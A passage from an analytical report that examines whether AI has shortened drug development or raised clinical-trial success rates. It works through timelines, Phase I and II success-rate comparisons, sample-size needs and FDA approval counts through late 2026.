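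The other cause is the time between trials, when companies analyse results, decide whether to continue, and prepare for the next phase. The IQVIA Institute reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. Roland put them at 17 months in total for a typical programme in 2024, down from a pandemic peak of 32 in 2022. The Applied Clinical Trials article attributes the gaps to late decisions and poorly matched resources. Funding may also matter, because small companies now start 68% of trials, up from 56% in 2019, and many must raise money between phases. The article suggests that AI could shorten the gaps by helping companies plan ahead, but its author works for a company that sells this kind of help.

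The longer gaps explain three of the roughly 13 months added since 2024. Enrolment took 1.4 months longer per trial, or about four months over three trials. That leaves about half the increase unexplained. Longer treatment or follow-up might account for some of it, but the medians of separate stages don't add up exactly to the median of the whole.

The 10-year figure can't be used to judge whether AI speeds up discovery, because IQVIA measures from the start of Phase I, while Insilico measures only up to the selection of a drug candidate. Also, a drug approved in 2025 after ten years of trials entered Phase I in about 2015, five years before the first AI-designed drug did. The figure is more relevant to claims that AI is already making trials much faster. IQVIA sees no effect of AI on overall speed so far.

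AI's effect could appear sooner in some parts of the process, such as trial setup. But pharmaphorum's *Clinical trial setup times fall sharply in UK* (2026) reports a 35% fall in setup times following changes to regulation. In the United States, the FDA is piloting a faster route into human trials, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA unveils framework for its expedited IND pilot* (2026). People may wrongly attribute time savings like these to AI unless someone compares companies that use it with companies that don't.

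### How much time AI could remove

Koller's newsletter, Deep Phenotype, based its estimate of an 11 to 17% saving on the Paul model's 108 months from candidate to launch. It replaced the model's figure for regulatory review with a later one and divided the total into four parts:

| Part of the path | Months | Share AI could remove | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating and observing patients | 54 | None | 0 |
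| Running trials | 26 | 40–60% | 10.4–15.6 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | None | 0 |
| Preclinical work | 12 | 10–25% | 1.2–3.0 |
| Total | 108 | 11–17% | 11.6–18.6 |

Companies that sell AI tools often promise to cut trial timelines by 30 to 50%. Deep Phenotype argues that these promises mostly apply to the work of running trials, which takes up only a quarter of development time. This correction is useful, but the paper's breakdown of that time has some weak points.

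The 26 months for running trials is what remains of the 108 after subtracting the other three parts. It includes all 18 months of Phase I, even though volunteers are taking the drug for much of that time. If half of Phase I can't be shortened, the total saving falls to between 7 and 12%. The remainder also includes only six of the 60 months of Phases II and III, which seems too few. Deep Phenotype cites a median of about 17 months just to get all of a trial's sites ready after the company approves the trial plan.

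A bigger problem is that enrolment and observation overlap. A trial that enrols patients over 24 months and follows each of them for 12 takes 36 months. Some patients are under observation throughout, but faster enrolment can't shorten the last 12 months. Deep Phenotype counts the overlap as observation and assumes that AI can't shorten it. At IQVIA's figure of about 16 months per trial, enrolment for Phases II and III takes around 32 months. If AI cut that by a quarter, it would save another eight months and raise the total saving to between 18 and 25%.

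The 108-month figure may also be out of date. If clinical development now takes 10 years and preclinical work still takes one, the path is 132 months long. If the extra two years were all spent running trials, AI would save 16 to 25% of the total time under the same assumptions. Deep Phenotype itself tests a case where observation takes up 40% of the path instead of half, and finds that AI could remove 15 to 23%.

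So the estimate of 11 to 17% could be somewhat low, but it would take much more optimistic assumptions to get beyond about a quarter. Adding faster discovery doesn't change the picture as much as you might expect. If every company got from target to candidate in Insilico's 13 months instead of the Paul model's 54, and AI also saved the full 18.6 months after that, the whole path would shrink from 162 months to about 102. Medicines would arrive five years sooner, a large gain for patients, but development would be only 1.6 times as fast. (Niazi's review cites estimates that AI could cut discovery timelines by 30 to 50%. Those percentages apply to the first 54 months, so they can't be set beside Deep Phenotype's.)

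The biggest additional saving would come from reading results earlier. If regulators accepted an early sign of benefit that halved the 54 months of observation, that would save 27 months. Together with Deep Phenotype's other savings, it would remove 36 to 42% of the path from candidate to launch. The gain may be smaller for a single drug. Cutting rentosertib's Phase III trial from 52 weeks to 12 would save only about nine of the 37 months between the first dose and the planned results, because Insilico would still have to recruit patients. Regulators might also want a longer trial to check safety.

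An early sign of this kind is usually a biomarker, such as the level of a protein in the blood. One candidate from Insilico's Phase IIa trial of rentosertib is COL1A1, a protein involved in making collagen. Its blood levels fell in patients on the drug, and larger falls tended to go with better lung capacity. The trial was small, so the result is worth following up, but it is far from enough for a regulator to accept COL1A1 in place of lung capacity.

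Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at Merck, recalls that a company needed a lot of evidence before it would stop a drug because of one. Persuading a regulator to accept a biomarker as the main measure in a trial is much harder. Researchers first have to show that the biomarker predicts the later outcome, which means following patients until that outcome can be measured. The biomarker doesn't shorten trials run while they gather that evidence. Shaywitz adds that a validated biomarker also helps competitors, so the company that pays for the work may not earn the money back, and public funders or disease charities may have to pay instead. If Insilico also measures COL1A1 in its Phase III trial, the results would help show whether an early fall in COL1A1 predicts lung capacity a year later.

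## Comparing success rates in clinical trials

A validated biomarker would bring good drugs to patients sooner, but the same share of drugs would still fail. To find out whether AI drugs fail less often, you compare their phase success rate with that of other drugs. The phase success rate is the share of drugs finishing a trial phase that succeed, where success can mean either meeting the phase's aims or moving on to the next phase. These two definitions can give very different rates for the same drugs.

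### One record, four success rates

Suppose a company has put 20 drugs into Phase I. Ten met the trial's aims and went on to Phase II. Another four met the aims, but the company dropped them because money was short or a competitor was ahead. Two were unsafe, and four are still in Phase I.

| Rule | Drugs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished drugs that met the trial's aims | 14 of 16 | 88% |
| Finished drugs that moved on, leaving out those dropped for commercial reasons | 10 of 12 | 83% |
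| Finished drugs that moved on | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| All drugs started that have moved on so far | 10 of 20 | 50% |

Any of these rates is reasonable to report, as long as you give the rule. But comparing the first row for AI drugs with an industry average calculated like the third is misleading. This company would seem to beat the average by 25 points even if its drugs were exactly average.

Counting unfinished trials as failures, as the last row does, penalises any young company. Leaving them out can bias the rate in either direction. The rate may be too low because safety problems can end trials early, so that failures are known before successes, or too high because companies may announce good results at once and delay announcing bad ones.

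The industry average also depends on which drugs it includes. In the Paul model, 54% of drugs pass Phase I and 34% pass Phase II. Cancer drugs do much worse. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) gives failure rates for 2017 to 2025 that imply 35% pass Phase I, 21% pass Phase II and 56% pass Phase III. Multiplying these gives 4.1%, the overall success rate it cites for cancer drugs.

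Patient selection also affects success rates. Some trials admit only people with a particular biomarker, such as a mutation the drug is meant to act on. Singhera and colleagues cite an analysis covering 2011 to 2020 in which drugs passed Phase II 46% of the time with this kind of selection and 28% without it. The biomarker may not be the only reason for the gap, but an AI company that always selected patients this way could expect to beat the industry average comfortably even if its drugs were no better than average.

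### The first estimate

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, by Jayatunga and colleagues at BCG, gave the first success rates for AI drugs. It counted 75 AI-discovered molecules, most of which had no result yet. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I (87.5%) and 4 of 10 in Phase II (40%). *Redefining drug discovery* reports that the data run to the end of 2023 and gives historical Phase I success rates of 40 to 65%.

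With so few drugs, luck could have moved these rates a long way. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives:

| Phase | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 69 to 96% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17 to 69% |

The Phase I interval lies just above the historical range. If the true rate were 65%, the top of that range, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about 1.3% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the Phase I result, but the two rates may use different rules for counting a success or cover different kinds of drugs.

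The Phase II result, four successes out of ten, is weak evidence of the true success rate for AI drugs. It is reasonably consistent with a rate about half the Paul model's 34% or about twice it. If ordinary drugs pass 29% of the time, a group of ten would have at least four successes about one time in three.

Many articles repeat these numbers, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an analysis by the investment-data firm PitchBook, which almost certainly reused BCG's figures. The article reports that AI companies have a success rate of 80 to 90% in Phase I, against an industry average of 40 to 65%, and 40% in Phase II. It adds that AI companies had completed only ten trials, which matches the ten drugs with Phase II results in the BCG study. An independent count would be very unlikely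 to agree with BCG's on every figure.

PitchBook compares the same four Phase II successes with a baseline of 29% and finds an 11-point advantage. Other reviews, including Singhera's, put the historical average at about 40% and find no advantage.

### IQVIA's comparison

The only other estimate with its own data seems to be IQVIA's. IQVIA looked at small drug companies over the latest three-year window and found that 75% of their AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, which it calls a substantial advantage over programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI programmes had got through Phase III to analyse.

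This is a better comparison than BCG's in two ways. Both groups come from the same period and the same kind of company, so changes in the industry since the 1990s can't explain the gap. IQVIA also checked that each programme really had used AI and didn't rely on companies' own labels. The 75% is lower than BCG's 87.5%, but it falls well inside BCG's interval, so the two results don't conflict. (They may also share some drugs, in which case they aren't fully independent.)

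IQVIA's public accounts describe the group of AI programmes as "relatively small" but don't give its size or the success rate of the programmes without AI. Readers need both numbers. The size greatly affects how uncertain the AI success rate is. If 15 of 20 programmes had succeeded, the 95% interval would run from 53 to 89%, and the true rate could be ordinary. If 75 of 100 had succeeded, the interval would run from 66 to 82%.

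The vetting could also skew the group towards successful drugs. Verifying that a programme used AI requires evidence such as a paper or a detailed announcement, and companies have more reason to produce these for drugs that are doing well. It is unclear whether this affected IQVIA's group, but a group chosen before anyone knew the results would show whether it did.

IQVIA argues that the Phase II result makes the Phase I advantage more believable. If AI companies were pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of those drugs should fail in Phase II. The logic is sound, and we can use the Paul model to estimate the size of the drop. In that model, 54 of 100 drugs pass Phase I and about 18 of those pass Phase II. If a lenient company passed 75 through Phase I, only the same 18 would pass Phase II, so its Phase II rate would be 24% instead of 34%. A ten-point drop could easily go unnoticed in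 a small group of programmes, so IQVIA's result counts against the idea that companies are pushing weak drugs through Phase I, without ruling it out.

The IQVIA Institute overstates the finding when its summary lists "increased success rates among AI-driven programs", because the increase was in one phase at one kind of company. Success rates for the whole industry did not change from the year before, but that is weak evidence against AI improving success rates, because AI molecules were only about 1% of drugs in clinical development in the BCG count. If 1% of the drugs entering Phase I succeeded 75% of the time instead of 54%, the industry's average would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Even five times as many AI drugs would raise it by only about one point.

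The industry's success rates also change for reasons that have little to do with AI-discovered drugs. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* (2025) attributes a 2024 rise in clinical programme productivity to better success in Phase III, which hardly any AI-discovered drugs had reached.

### Why AI drugs might do better in Phase I

The simplest explanation is that AI produces better molecules. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, find this the most natural reading because Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule itself, such as whether people tolerate it and how their bodies absorb and clear it. Software can screen for these properties before anyone takes the drug. Such an improvement would also have a precedent in the 1990s, when chemists learned to avoid badly absorbed molecules. Scientific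 Computing World reports that molecules from AI-first companies tend to be safer and better tolerated than conventional ones. But the companies' choice of targets could explain this difference even if AI had contributed nothing to the molecules' safety.

Bender and colleagues, whom Singhera and colleagues cite, argue that most AI programmes work on familiar biology with familiar chemistry, where unexpected problems are less likely. If earlier drugs have blocked a protein, doctors know roughly what blocking it does to people. Judging by IQVIA's verified programmes, AI companies do seem to choose such targets, and Scientific Computing World reports that most AI-first molecules in trials act on established targets.

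Another problem of this kind is that the BCG study includes existing drugs that AI matched to a new disease. People have usually taken these drugs before, so the drugs should nearly always pass Phase I. If six of the 24 drugs were of this kind and all six passed, the success rate for the rest would be 15 of 18, or 83%. If twelve were of this kind and all twelve passed, it would be 9 of 12, or 75%.

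Companies may also report their successes more readily than their failures. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that many of the outcomes in the BCG study came from the companies rather than independent registries. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* describes AI companies that brought drugs into trials with fanfare and later "quietly shelved them". Exscientia, for instance, disclosed in a pipeline update that it was winding down a trial of a cancer drug.

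If the study had missed nine Phase I failures, the Phase I success rate would be 21 of 33, or 64%, which is within the historical range. Nine seems like a lot, because according to Singhera and colleagues, 67 of the 75 molecules were still in trials in 2023 and only eight had left. The study already counted nine failures, three in Phase I and six in Phase II, so at least one of those drugs must have continued in another trial. Most hidden failures would therefore have to be among drugs that companies still listed as active. That can happen, but having to assume it makes selective reporting less convincing as the whole explanation.

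Finally, commercial decisions may have made it unclear what counts as success. For example, the developers of DSP-1181 dropped it after Phase I despite a good safety record. It counts as a success if success means meeting the trial's aims, but not if it means advancing to the next phase. Lopes and colleagues don't say which definition they used for the 21 successes. Reclassifying just one of them as a failure would give an interval of 64 to 93%, which overlaps the historical range. Niazi cites an analysis that found AI compounds progressing through trials at much the same rate as other compounds. That finding and the Phase I advantage could both be true if AI drugs met their aims more often and companies then dropped more of them.

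Researchers could separate these explanations with records that mostly exist already:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better molecules | Compare each new AI molecule with conventional ones for the same target and disease | AI molecules still do better |
| Safer targets | Make the same comparison | The advantage disappears |
| Selective reporting | List every AI drug when it enters Phase I and follow all of them | The rate falls once silent drugs count |
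| Commercial decisions | Calculate both groups' rates under each rule | The advantage appears under only one rule |

IQVIA's comparison partly meets the third and fourth tests, because the same analysts selected and counted both groups. But it doesn't match the groups by target. Familiar targets probably explain a good part of the gap in success rates, and better molecules may well explain some of the rest.

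### Why Phase II is the harder test

A drug can pass Phase I by being safe, but it usually has to benefit patients to pass Phase II. Whether it benefits them depends largely on its biological target.

Software that predicts trial results provides some evidence for the importance of the target. Singhera and colleagues describe inClinico, which Aliper and colleagues trained on more than 55,000 trials that began before 2018 to predict which drugs will go from Phase II to Phase III. One measure of such a system's accuracy is how often it ranks a drug that advanced above one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Using information about the target, inClinico scored 84%, compared with only 58% using information about the trial's design.

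Predictions like these could make success rates misleading. A company that tested only the drugs with the best predicted chances would fail less often, even if none of its drugs were any better. It would probably also work on targets that had succeeded before, because the software learned from past trials. Singhera and colleagues warn that this could make new trials less original. In the extreme case, a company that only copied approved drugs could have a very high success rate but do little for patients who have no treatment.

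Drugs developed with AI have so far shown an advantage in Phase I and no detectable advantage in Phase II. You would expect this pattern if AI had improved molecules but not the choice of targets, or if AI companies had picked safe targets and AI had improved nothing. Jacobsen, quoted in Scientific Computing World, says there are too few cases for statistics, but that if the first few drugs are a guide, current AI methods may not do much for efficacy.

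Even a Phase II success doesn't always show that a drug benefits patients. As Stańczak and Niazi point out, rentosertib's Phase IIa trial mainly tested safety, and lung capacity was a secondary measure. If success means meeting the trial's main aim, the drug would have succeeded even if patients' lungs had not improved. Comparisons of Phase II success rates should therefore separate trials that mainly test safety from those that mainly test benefit.

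### From phase rates to approvals

The BCG study's most quoted projection is that a drug's chance of getting from Phase I to approval could rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. TipRanks' *Success Rate as High as 90% for AI-Discovered Drugs* reports this rise as having already happened. It can't have happened yet, because hardly any AI drugs have been through Phase III.

You can reproduce the projection by multiplying the rates for each stage. The rates below are one set that works:

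| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III and regulatory review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other drugs | 50% | 40% | 25–50% | 5–10% |
| AI drugs | 90% | 40% | 25–50% | 9–18% |

All of the projected improvement comes from Phase I, where the success rate is 1.8 times as high for reasons still in dispute. If the Phase I rate were IQVIA's 75% instead of 90%, the overall rate for AI drugs would be 7.5 to 15%.

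PitchBook projects a larger rise, from about 8% to 18%, and the reason is its lower baseline for Phase II. Start from the 7.9% overall rate that OpenAI and *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* both cite. If 52.5% of drugs pass Phase I (the middle of the historical range) and 29% pass Phase II, then about 52% must get through the remaining stages. Putting in the AI rates gives

87.5% × 40% × 52% ≈ 18%.

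Here the overall rate is 2.3 times as high, partly because PitchBook treats four successes out of ten in Phase II as a real improvement, though it could be due to chance.

Both projections also assume that AI drugs will pass Phase III and regulatory review as often as other drugs do. Nobody has tested this on a group of AI drugs. They might do better, since some late failures come from safety problems that a better molecule would avoid, or worse, if small Phase II trials have let through drugs that don't work. In the table's more optimistic case, the gain would disappear if the success rate for these last stages fell from 50% to 28%.

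The success rates for the first two phases are also very uncertain. If 50% of drugs succeed in the last stages, the low ends of the two confidence intervals give an overall success rate of about 6%, and the high ends give 33%. This range is too wide, since both true rates are unlikely to lie at the same extreme, but the ordinary rate of 10% is well inside it.

### How many drugs a fair test needs

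Suppose that 30% of ordinary drugs pass Phase II and that AI raises this to 40%. That would be a valuable improvement, with a third more drugs going forward, and much of its value would lie in the money saved on failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, using the usual standard that allows a false alarm 5% of the time, the number of drugs needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356.

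The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The first square root measures how much the results would scatter if both groups had the same rate of 35%, and the second does the same if the rates really are 40% and 30%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements take far more drugs to detect than large ones:

| True Phase II rate for AI drugs, against 30% for others | Drugs needed in each group |
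|---|---|
| 35% | 1,377 |
| 40% | 356 |
| 50% | 93 |
| 60% | 42 |

The ten drugs in the BCG study are far too few to reliably detect a ten-point improvement in success rate. Even if other drugs were known for certain to succeed 30% of the time, at least seven of the ten would have to succeed for the difference to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. Drugs with a true success rate of 40% would do that only about 5% of the time, so "no better than average in Phase II" is too strong a conclusion.

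Treating the historical success rate as known would cut the number of AI drugs needed from 356 to about 172 and remove the need for a comparison group. Records exist for thousands of past drugs, but their success rate differs by more than ten percentage points between kinds of drugs and trials, as the figures for cancer and biomarkers show. Choosing the wrong rate could create an apparent effect of AI or hide a real one.

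It will take years to get enough results to compare success rates. According to IntuitionLabs, only eight of the 117 drugs in the oncology society's count, Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, had completed Phase II. The earlier BCG study counted ten, most likely because it used different rules. If the later count left out abandoned drugs, it would be a poor basis for a success rate.

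By the larger count that Singh and Hamza repeat, about 56 AI programmes are in Phase II. If each takes 30 months, as in the Paul model, about 22 will finish per year. At that pace, reaching 172 results would take roughly seven more years, and reaching 356 would take roughly fifteen. A growing pipeline or an effect much larger than ten points would shorten the wait.

Comparing two drugs directly in one trial is a quicker way to test the quality of molecules. Takeda's trial of zasocitinib against an older drug with the same target measured how much better one molecule was than the other, and one pair of drugs was enough because many patients took each. A few dozen such trials could show whether AI-designed molecules usually beat conventional ones, but not whether AI chooses better targets, because both drugs in each trial would have the same target.

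## Counting new approvals

Doctors can't normally prescribe a drug until a regulator approves it, so approvals are the first of the six measures that most patients would notice. They are also easy to look up. But the number of approvals responds slowly to changes in the laboratory and varies a lot from year to year, so it is a much better test of a claim of tenfold progress than of a claim of 20%.

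### What each count includes

News reports usually quote the FDA's yearly count of "novel" drugs, meaning drugs never before approved or marketed in the United States. This count covers only the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* explains that a second centre handles vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. The usual count therefore leaves out the gene therapy for inherited deafness listed in the FDA's *2026 Biological License Application Approvals* (2026). IQVIA instead counts launches of novel active substances, so a medicine enters its figures when it goes on sale.

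For 2025, the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) and the IQVIA Institute give these totals:

| What the count covers | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Novel drugs from the FDA's main drug centre | 46 |
| Novel products from both FDA centres | 58 |
| Novel active substances launched in the United States | 53 |
| Novel active substances launched anywhere | 79 |
| Novel active substances launched only in China | 30 |

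The FDA's count of 46 and IQVIA's count of 79 differ because they follow different rules, not because approvals rose. IQVIA's global figure also depends heavily on China. Only 49 of the 79 medicines went on sale outside China, and Citeline reports that more new drugs now launch first in China than in the United States. Growth in China's drug industry could raise the global count even if AI had no effect.

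Counts differ even for a single country. For the United States from 2021 to 2025, the FDA's main centre approved 237 novel drugs, while IQVIA counted 270 launches. *Regulatory approval assessments in the EU and comparator countries* (2026), from the European drug industry's association, EFPIA, reports 253 US approvals, compared with 296 in China, 231 in the European Union and 183 in Japan. Looking for a trend requires using the same series throughout.

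The FDA also acknowledges that some drugs it classes as "novel" for administrative purposes are closely related to older ones. Its 2025 list includes Keytruda Qlex, which combines a cancer antibody sold since 2014 with a new enzyme. The FDA occasionally changes a drug's status afterwards, which may be why SCI gives 55 approvals for 2023 and the FDA's latest chart gives 54.

### Ten flat years and a busy 2026

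The FDA's main centre has approved this many novel drugs a year:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 | 57 |

The 2026 figure comes from Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), which matches the FDA's own list. It already exceeds the total for every full year since 2018. That comparison understates the rise because 2026 isn't over. PharmaVoice reports that the FDA had approved 39 novel drugs by late November 2025 and 43 by the same time in 2024, so 2026 is running 46% ahead of 2025 and a third ahead of 2024.

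Approvals were flat in the decade before 2026, with 228 from 2016 to 2020 and 237 from 2021 to 2025. The big rise came earlier, since the FDA puts the average since 2007 at 38 a year, which implies about 29 a year from 2007 to 2015, compared with 46.5 a year from 2016 to 2025. Approvals can evidently rise by 60% without AI-designed drugs, the first of which entered human trials only in 2020.

AI-designed molecules can't explain the busy 2026 either. By the Paul model, a typical drug approved in 2026 became a candidate in about 2017. AI could have helped in other ways, for example by speeding up trial paperwork, and a saving like that would reach the count quickly. It would also be temporary:

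extra approvals = approvals per year × years saved.

If every drug near the end of development suddenly moved forward by four months, there would be about 17 extra approvals, roughly 2026's lead over the previous two years. But there is little reason to credit AI with that lead, because IQVIA found that development took longer in 2025, and anything else that shifts the timing of approvals has the same effect. PharmaVoice describes mass layoffs, a government shutdown and more missed review deadlines at the FDA in 2025, so some of the 2026 approvals may have been delayed from 2025.

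### When AI could show up

If a company chose a drug candidate in early 2024, the drug would launch in early 2033, based on the nine years from candidate to launch in the Paul model.

Real drugs vary a good deal around this date. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, looked at 340 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2022. They measured the time from a company's application to start human trials (known as an IND) to approval. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a longer estimate, based on data from 2011 to 2020. Adding a year of preclinical work to each gives the following dates:

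| Basis for the estimate | Years from first human trials to approval | Approval of a candidate chosen in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expedited drugs, fastest quarter | 4.8 or less | Late 2029 or sooner |
| Expedited drugs, median | 7.0 | Early 2032 |
| Paul model | 8.0 | Early 2033 |
| Drugs with no expedited programme, median | 8.3 | Spring 2033 |
| IQVIA's median for 2025 | 10.0 | Early 2035 |
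| *Valuation of Medical Innovation* | 10.5 | Mid-2035 |
| Drugs with no expedited programme, slowest quarter | 11.4 or more | Spring 2036 or later |

A few AI drugs from that time could therefore win approval before 2030, but most of those that succeed will come in the 2030s.

The wait is longer if you count from an earlier point. A target chosen in early 2024 would lead to a medicine in mid-2037 by the Paul model, or in early 2034 if the company found its candidate in Insilico's 13 months. Many AI drug companies are start-ups, and *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 13.5 years from a company's first financing to the approval of its drug. The study covered only nine companies, all of them successful. At the median pace, a start-up that first raised money in July 2021, when AlphaFold's predictions came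 out, would have an approved drug at the start of 2035.

If AI mainly helps by opening up new areas of basic science, even these dates are too early. *Timelines of translational science* put the median time from the beginnings of a technology to its first approved drug at 36 years, of which clinical trials and review took only eight.

The fact that approvals stayed flat up to 2025 counts against any claim that AI had already brought many more medicines to patients by then. But neither the flat years nor the rise in 2026 is evidence of whether AI has improved drug discovery.

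The earlier stages are more informative. If companies had started choosing many more drug candidates in 2024, applications to begin human trials should have risen in 2025, and more drugs should have started Phase II from mid-2026. The FDA's main centre received over 3,000 such applications in 2025, a number it calls comparable with recent years. The IQVIA Institute reports that slightly fewer Phase I trials started, and Citeline's count of new drugs entering the pipeline barely changed.

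Chance is unlikely to explain the flat number of applications. With 3,000 a year, random variation would normally change the total by less than 4%, so a 20% rise would have been obvious. The total is still an imperfect measure of new drug candidates, because academic researchers also file these applications, often to study drugs that are already on the market. And if AI improved candidates without adding to their number, the first sign would be a higher success rate in trials, not more trials. But there was no general surge of new candidates by 2025, whatever individual AI companies achieved.

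IQVIA doesn't expect a jump in drug launches soon. It forecasts 70 to 80 launches a year worldwide for the next five years, or 350 to 400 in total, based on the drugs now in late-stage trials and past success rates. There were 388 launches in the last five years.

### How much is noise

Yearly approvals vary even when nothing about research has changed. If they arrive independently at an average of 50 a year, the standard deviation is the square root of 50, or about 7. In 95% of years the count would then fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

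50 ± 1.96 × √50 ≈ 36 to 64.

A true rise of 20%, to 60 a year, would fall well within that range, so you couldn't recognise it from one year's figures. Even the 2026 total would fall within it, at about 63, if approvals continue at the average pace of the year so far.

Approvals are not fully independent, because a staffing problem at the FDA or a rush of applications affects many drugs at once. An FDA spokesperson told PharmaCircle that the count sometimes rises or falls sharply from year to year and depends largely on how many applications come in. Over the ten years to 2025, the standard deviation was 10.4, about 1.5 times what chance alone would produce. Nearly all of the excess comes from 2016, which had 22 approvals. Without that year, the standard deviation is 6.2. The range of 36 to 64 therefore seems about right for ordinary years, but an unusual year can fall well outside it.

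Adding up several years helps. Suppose approvals total 250 in one five-year period and 300 in the next. The standard error of the difference is

√(250 + 300) ≈ 23.5,

so the gap of 50 is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. That makes five years sound like enough, but the totals themselves would vary. If the true rate rose from 50 to 60 a year, two five-year totals would differ by enough to pass the threshold only about 57% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of years needed on each side of it is

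n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (50 + 60) ÷ (60 − 50)² ≈ 8.6.

| True rise | Approvals per year | Years of data needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 33 |
| 20% | 60 | 9 |
| 50% | 75 | 2 |
| 100% | 100 | Less than 1 |
| Tenfold | 500 | Less than a month |

A tenfold rise in approvals would be obvious without statistics. The FDA would be approving about 42 novel drugs a month, up from about four, and chance could not explain that. If Amodei's forecast came true for medicines as well as for discoveries, approvals would rise this much, although it could take most of a decade.

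AI drugs now in trials can't produce a change of that size. If each of the 165 programmes in the count that Singh and Hamza repeat had the Paul model's ordinary chance of reaching the market from its current phase, about 33 would succeed. That is about four a year worldwide over eight years, and some would replace drugs that the same companies would have developed without AI. Zasocitinib could be among the first, with a US decision due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

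If AI made each of these drugs 50 percent more likely to succeed, that would be a major achievement, but it would add only about two approvals a year, far too few to notice in a count that can vary by 14 by chance. Detecting the improvement would require tracking the AI drugs and comparing their success rates with those of similar drugs.

### Approvals of unequal value

The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) includes Rasonque, a treatment for metastatic pancreatic cancer, and Ambelvist, a contrast agent that makes lesions easier to see on MRI scans, and each counts as one approval. In November, the FDA approved two drugs for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, within a week of each other. Both act on the same protein, and Laafon notes that patients already had several drugs against it. A few days later, the FDA approved the first treatment for one form of muscular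 dystrophy, Welgemda. The two similar drugs add twice as much to the count as Welgemda does.

The simplest way to allow for this is to count only first-in-class drugs. The FDA gave that label to 20 of its 46 novel drugs in 2025, and BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) found that the number was flat compared with the year before. However, a new mechanism doesn't guarantee a large benefit, and the smaller count is noisier. If the average is 20 a year, chance alone can move the yearly count between about 11 and 29, and detecting a 20% rise would take about 22 years of data before the rise and another 22 after it.

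A finer scale counts more of the approvals by giving some of them partial credit. *Breast cancer drugs* sorts 42 approved uses into 11 that were the first treatment for that use, 20 that were an advance on existing treatments and 11 that only added to them. You could give full credit to the first group, half credit to the second and none to the third, for a score of 21. Half credit is a judgement, so anyone comparing years should fix the weights before looking at the results.

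Another approach is to weight each drug by how much it helps. In November the FDA approved Sunharbo for people who have recently had a stroke or a warning sign of one. In a trial of 12,327 people, it cut the risk of ischaemic stroke by 26% compared with placebo, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 9, 2026* (2026). Later that month the FDA approved Ekitna for a rare digestive-tract tumour. Patients who took it with an older drug went a median of 16.5 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 9.2 months for patients who took the older drug alone.

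These benefits are hard to compare. Extra months without disease progression may not mean a longer life. A 26% cut in stroke risk prevents a stroke in about two of every 100 people if their risk was 8%, but in only about one of every 200 if it was 2%.

Health economists convert a drug's benefits into quality-adjusted life years, where a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. They multiply the number of patients by each patient's gain over the best existing treatment. A hypothetical drug that gives 500 people with a rare disease four extra healthy years each adds 2,000 quality-adjusted life years. Another that gives 400,000 people an extra healthy week each adds about 8,000. By this measure, the second drug does about four times as much good, even though none of its users would notice the difference. Some people will reasonably think the first matters more.

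Another advantage of measuring health gained is that it includes new uses of existing drugs. The FDA's approval of Wilserdly for advanced breast cancer on 16 November 2026 added one to the count of novel drugs, but its approval of the same drug for early breast cancer a week later added nothing. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (2026) reports that 92.4% of early-stage patients on the drug were alive and free of invasive disease after three years, against 89.6% on standard treatment. That is about one more patient in every 36, and the second approval could easily turn out to be the more valuable one. Baricitinib's approval for COVID-19, the clearest case so far of AI contributing to an approval, is missing from the count for the same reason.

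The drawback is that when a drug is approved, nobody yet knows how much it will improve health. Nine of the 57 approvals in 2026 were "accelerated", which means they rest on an early sign such as tumour shrinkage and the company still has to confirm the benefit. A weighted total for 2026 would need years of revision as doctors learned how well the drugs work and how many people take them.

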